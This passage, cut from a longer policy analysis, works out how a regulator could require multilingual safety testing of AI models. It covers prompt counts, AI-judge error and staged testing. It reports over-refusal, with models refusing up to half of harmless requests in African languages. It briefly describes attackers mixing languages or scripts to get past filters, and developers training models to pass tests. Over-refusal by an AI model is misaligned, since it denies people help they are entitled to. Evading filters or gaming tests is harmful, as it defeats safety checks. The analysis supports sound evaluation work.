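|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi commitments | No | Underrepresented languages and cultures, with no list | None | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | None | Evaluation results for regulators; systemic-risk assessment for the most capable models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
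| EU code of practice | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance | None | Assessment of four set risks and any others identified | None for declining to sign; the Act's fines still apply |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | None, but developers must list supported languages | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, from large developers | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
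| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | None | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, from large developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The people on whom the system will be used | Accuracy for specific groups | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, generally whichever is higher |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | No | Patient subgroups, such as age, sex and race | Performance by subgroup | None, but the FDA can withhold permission to sell |

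## A coverage requirement worked out for one model

A regulator writing a coverage rule would have to decide which languages to test, how many prompts to use and what to do about a bad result. These choices largely determine how much work the rule requires and which problems it reveals. For a hypothetical model used in 40 languages, comparing every language with English would take about 16,000 hours of human grading per release. Screening all 40 and testing further only where there is a reason to would take about 2,500 hours, but it would miss about a third of the languages in which the model is moderately weak.

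Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 1% of test requests in English and 35 other languages, 2% in three others, and 8% in Hausa. Nobody knows these rates before testing.

### Groups, harms and tasks

The regulator could require tests in every language that has at least 100,000 weekly users in the developer's records. All 40 languages meet this threshold.

Adding traits quickly makes testing impractical. Crossing 40 languages with 5 age bands, 2 sexes and 4 kinds of harm gives 1,600 combinations. At 2,300 prompts each, a figure explained below, the developer would need 3.7 million prompts. If a person took five minutes to grade each answer, grading would take about 307,000 hours, or 170 years of full-time work. At the usual 5% significance level, about 80 of the 1,600 combinations would also look different by chance. The regulator could leave out sex, which few prompts reveal, and require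 a separate test for users under 18 only in the six most used languages.

The four harms might be dangerous health advice, encouragement of self-harm, help with violence and help with fraud. An automated attacker can search a fixed list of harms thoroughly but can't detect that one is missing, and Gaikwad's argument for outside evaluators centres on this weakness. The regulator could therefore reserve a tenth of the prompts for harms that local testers propose.

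The test also needs harmless requests on the same subjects, to catch over-refusal. Over-refusal is more common than harmful answers, so it takes fewer prompts to measure. About 430 per language are enough to tell a refusal rate of 5% from one of 10%. A set of 400 locally written questions on everyday matters such as health and public services would reveal large gaps in capability.

### How many prompts

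Suppose the developer sends 75 requests about self-harm in Hausa and gets no harmful answers. If the true failure rate were 3.9%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.961⁷⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the result rules out only rates above about 4%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes nearly 30,000.

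Comparing two languages takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5% level, a tester needs this many prompts in each language:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates. For rates of 1% and 2%, the top of the fraction is about 0.232 and the bottom is 0.0001, so *n* is about 2,300. Comparing 39 languages with English calls for a stricter significance threshold of 5% divided by 39, which replaces 1.96 with 3.22 and raises *n* to about 4,900.

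Testing against a fixed limit requires fewer answers, because the limit has no sampling error. Suppose the limit is 2% and a language passes if at most 12 of 1,000 answers are harmful. A language with a true rate of 2% would pass about 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would pass 79% of the time.

| What the test can establish | Prompts per language | Human grading |
|---|---|---|
| Rate is below 4%, if no answer is harmful | 75 | 6 hours |
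| Rate is below 1%, if no answer is harmful | 299 | 25 hours |
| Rate is below a 2% limit, if it is really 1% | 1,000 | 83 hours |
| Rate is 2% and not 1% as in English | 2,300 | 190 hours |
| The same, after correcting for 39 comparisons | 4,900 | 410 hours |

English can also be a poor standard. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models from five developers in ten languages. The failure rate was highest in English for 22 of them, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. Such a model would already meet a rule that only required other languages to match English. The invented rule therefore uses the 2% limit.

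### Who writes and grades the tests

A public institute could write one private set of prompts to test every developer's models, much as NIST uses private photographs to test face recognition. This would spread the cost of writing and translating the prompts well. Testers can't take the quality of either for granted. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 translated prompts from MultiJail, and 11% had notable problems. One translation had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which any model could safely explain.

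The institute might save money by generating many versions of each prompt. Neuwinger and colleagues made up to 15 harmful versions of each original prompt in each language, so 200 originals could yield 3,000 prompts in Hausa. But a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction, which Kaur recommends, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 15 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts provide only as much information as 1,250 independent ones.

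Automated grading could save more, since an AI judge can read thousands of answers overnight, but its mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If 1% of answers are harmful, it will flag 0.9 × 1% + 0.03 × 99%, or about 3.9%. About three-quarters of the apparent failures would be false alarms, and a language well within the limit would appear far over it.

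*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects the measured rate by subtracting the judge's false alarm rate, then dividing by the difference between the share of harmful answers the judge catches and the false alarm rate. Here, this gives (3.87% − 3%) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 1%, which is the true rate. But testers have to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have also graded. If they estimate the false alarm rate from 300 harmless answers, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is larger than the limit.

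It is better to use the judge to sort the answers. In a test of 4,900 prompts, people would check the 190 or so answers that the judge flags and a random 500 of the rest. This takes about 58 hours, compared with 410 for grading every answer. If none of the 500 are harmful, up to about 0.6% of all answers could still be harmful ones that the judge missed. In the 1,000-prompt test, grading every answer takes only 83 hours and sorting saves about half of that, so the regulator might as well have people grade them all.

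Judges are also too inconsistent across languages to use unchecked. In the joint exercise by public institutes, Vij and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. In the most common disagreement, the judge passed an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), the better of two judges matched people on all 50 Korean answers but only 35 of 50 in Swahili. The UK AI Security Institute reports average disagreement of about 23% for one model tested as an agent and about 28% for another, and found that judges were more lenient than people in most languages.

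High agreement rates can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed with human graders on 93% to 97% of answers. But if only 1% of answers are harmful, a judge that labelled everything safe would agree with people 99% of the time. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, finds that researchers tend to trust these judges too much and usually rely on just one.

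### Pooling languages and testing in stages

If six related languages have the same failure rate, the institute can combine their results. With 300 prompts in each, the margin of error falls from about 1.1 percentage points for one language to 0.5 for the group. But combining them can hide a language with a higher failure rate. If five languages have a rate of 1% and the sixth has a rate of 6%, the average is 1.8%, and the whole group appears to meet the 2% limit.

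Zhang and colleagues pool results more carefully. Their statistical model separately estimates how safe an AI model is overall, how hard each prompt is, how much difficulty each language adds, and whether a particular prompt is unusually hard in that language. When they withheld all the data for one language, the statistical model still correctly predicted which of two answers, one safe and one unsafe, was the unsafe one 87.5% of the time. These predictions would help an institute decide which languages to test first. They wouldn't justify skipping a language, because a statistical model can rank answers correctly and still get the overall failure rate wrong.

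Testing in stages is a safer way to reduce testing. The institute could screen each language with 300 prompts and run the full 1,000-prompt test only if at least five answers are harmful. Hausa would almost certainly go on to the full test. A language with a 2% harmful-answer rate would go on 72% of the time, and one with a 1% rate 18% of the time. The six most used languages would get the full test regardless, because a weakness there would affect the most people. So would any language in which an earlier version or an outside study had shown a problem. The full test should use new prompts and leave out the screening results, because some languages will reach it by chance and counting those results would make them look worse than they are.

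In the hypothetical case, staging cuts the first round of testing from 40,000 prompts to about 25,000, but more than a quarter of the languages with a 2% rate never get a full test. The screen also provides little information about each kind of harm, because its 300 prompts are split four ways, with 75 for each.

### What the developer publishes and what follows

For each language, the developer would publish the number of prompts, the number of harmful answers, the highest rate consistent with the result, and the refusal rate for harmless requests. It would also say who wrote the prompts and how often people checked the grading. A percentage alone can be ambiguous. Kaur's example is Anthropic's card for an old model, Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers couldn't work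 out the share of bad responses, which is what matters to users.

A language that fails would get one retest with 1,000 new prompts. If it fails again, the developer would have 90 days to fix the problem. Until then, it would have to label the model's safety in that language "not established", as drug labels do for children. If the rate is above 5%, as in Hausa, the developer would also have to replace the model's answers on the affected subjects with text that local experts have approved.

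### Four rules on the same model

The table compares this rule with three simpler ones. Under the disclosure rule, the developer tests seven languages of its choice with 1,000 prompts each. Under the minimum test, the developer runs the 300-prompt screen in every language and publishes the results. The performance floor applies the 1,000-prompt test to all 40 languages and bars the model from any language in which it fails twice. People grade every answer.

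| Rule | Prompts | Grading hours | Finds the problem in Hausa? | 2% languages found, of 3 | 1% languages failed by mistake, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 7,000 | 580 | Only if the developer tests Hausa | Probably none | None, as there is no limit |
| Minimum test | 12,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Not reliably | None, as there is no limit |
| Performance floor | 51,000 | 4,300 | Yes | 2.8 on average | 1.5 on average |
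| Deeper tests where justified | 30,000 | 2,500 | Yes | 2.0 on average | 0.5 on average |

The figures leave out the tests of harmless requests, everyday questions and users under 18, which would cost about the same under each of the last three rules.

The minimum test is the best value for finding a severe weakness, since about 24 of the model's 300 answers in Hausa would be harmful, but the developer may publish the result and do nothing about it. The floor finds nearly every weak language, but without the retest it would fail seven or eight acceptable ones by chance. Disclosure is the cheapest option, and a hospital in northern Nigeria would at least learn that nobody had tested the model in Hausa.

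If the regulator can make developers fix problems, the rule with deeper tests is the best compromise here. It takes about 40% fewer hours than the floor and makes a third as many mistaken findings, but it misses one weak language in three. The extra 1,500 hours over the minimum test are harder to justify if the regulator can only publish results.

### How far the argument from medicine goes

Gaikwad argues that AI testers are repeating a mistake from medicine. Early drug trials that left out women, and oximeter tests that mostly used light-skinned volunteers, gave valid results only for the people they covered. Gaikwad also cites cryptography, where experts had spent years checking the mathematics of bank security when Ross Anderson found in 1993 that almost all cash-machine fraud came from faulty implementation and human procedures. Gaikwad says that in each case people outside the original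 group of evaluators provided the remedy, helped by new funding and mandates.

The history of medical testing is better evidence that leaving groups out is a problem than that requiring their inclusion solves it. The 1993 law brought women into NIH-funded trials, but most researchers still didn't report results by sex, and the FDA's stricter oximeter tests are still a draft. An AI rule that required only inclusion would probably have similar results.

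Instead of testing more languages in advance, developers could fix problems as users report them. Gaikwad accepts that this has helped but points out that public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so a family in Kano that gets dangerous advice in Hausa is unlikely to appear in one. This is a strong reply, though developers also have private records of conversations that could reveal such cases.

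Gaikwad also names results that would count against the argument, such as finding that the harms English tests miss are spread randomly across languages. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the pattern depends on who made the model, so it isn't random. But English is sometimes the weakest language, so a regulator can't assume in advance where a new model will fail. This strengthens the case for testing each model and weakens the case for always worrying most about small languages.

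A coverage rule is more practical for AI testing than for drug trials. An institute can run 1,000 more prompts in a day, while a drug company may need years to recruit 1,000 more patients. A developer can also retrain a model that fails in Hausa, but a drug company that learns women clear its drug slowly can only change the dose or the label.

AI models also differ from drugs in ways that make a rule harder to apply. A drug stays the same for decades, while Anthropic alone published system cards for new models in April, June and September 2026. Grading four releases a year would take 10,000 hours under the compromise rule. For a minor update, the institute could rerun old prompts and have people check only the answers whose automated label had changed. A drug trial also records each patient's age and sex, whereas a test in Hausa reveals little about how the model treats a 15-year-old who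 speaks Hausa.

Weak safeguards in one language can also endanger people who don't speak it. The Frontier Model Forum describes attackers who mix languages in one request or write a language in a different script to get past filters. A rule based on the number of users would miss a language that only attackers use with the model, and testing one language at a time would miss the mixtures. Skilled testers need to look for both kinds of attack in a separate search.

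### Objections and replies

Onuoha and colleagues warn that claims of coverage can reassure people falsely. They cite the Kenyan institute's test of AI agents in Swahili, which covered fraud and leaks of private data but not hate speech or self-harm. Someone who heard about the test might think it covered Swahili safety as a whole. Kaur adds that a clean result applies only to requests like those in the test. Two widely used sets of harmful prompts had little in common with 9,089 real user queries.

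These are good reasons to publish results for each harm and to avoid calling a language "safe" after a 300-prompt screen. They are weaker reasons to skip testing, because without it people may assume that good results in English apply to Hausa. But people would probably trust a pass mark more than they should, however carefully the regulator worded it.

Developers may also train their models to pass the test. Onuoha and colleagues describe something like this for Swahili, in which a 2023 model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of harmful requests. By 2026 developers had largely fixed the problem for single requests, which are easy to test, but longer conversations still often produced harmful answers. The researchers acknowledge they can't show what caused the difference. The fix still protected real users, so training to a test does harm mainly when it leads everyone to stop looking for problems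 the test doesn't cover. Keeping the prompts private would help, as would regularly replacing test questions, which the Frontier Model Forum recommends. Some of the prompts should be long conversations.

Over-refusal is a more serious objection, because a limit on harmful answers gives developers a direct reason to refuse more. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused close to half of the harmless requests in a test covering English and six African languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open-weight models with copies whose refusal mechanism had been disabled, using harmless questions that sound sensitive. An AI judge chose the more helpful answer in each pair. Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English, and it also gave less protection in many of these languages.

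Limiting refusals would solve only part of this. On two of their three question sets, Yoon and colleagues found that refusals explained little of the gap. The models answered, but with less practical detail. Testers would therefore have to count refusals and grade how useful the answers are. The trade-off between preventing harmful answers and answering harmless requests also varies by model. In Neuwinger and colleagues' main test, Qwen 3.5 gave as few harmful answers to translated requests as GPT-OSS but refused far fewer harmless ones. On a second set, Qwen refused 17.0% of harmless requests and GPT-OSS 45.1%, so even the better model turned away many reasonable questions.

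A developer might respond to a strict rule, especially a performance floor, by withdrawing from small languages. This is a prediction, since no country has yet imposed such a rule on frontier models, but the incentive is real. If Hausa brings in little revenue, blocking it may be cheaper than improving the model's Hausa, and Hausa speakers might lose a tool that gives good answers most of the time.

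Grading a 300-prompt screen costs about $1,000 per language at an assumed $40 an hour, which alone is unlikely to make a developer drop a language. Retraining could cost much more, so the invented rule gives developers time and a warning label instead of an immediate ban. A developer might also remove a language from its official list while the model still answers in it. Neither of the two models that Vij and colleagues tested listed Cantonese, and one officially supported only English, yet both answered in Cantonese. Basing the rule on the languages people actually use would close this loophole.

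The last objection concerns priorities. The EU, California and New York wrote their rules for frontier models mainly to address catastrophic risk, and people who share that concern could argue that safety teams have no time for testing health advice in 40 languages. The two kinds of testing do compete for staff to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum says that few people have both the native fluency and the scientific knowledge needed to test for weapons risks in a given language.

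But the two kinds of testing mostly need different people and methods. A nurse who speaks Hausa can grade health advice but would be little use in testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. Large sets of prompts are also a poor way to look for very rare failures. In an example from Kaur, a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the aim is to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, one failed attack is as reassuring as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful answer. The regulator could leave weapons out of the 40-language test, use the screening results to identify the languages where safeguards look weakest, and require a few expert attacks in those languages.
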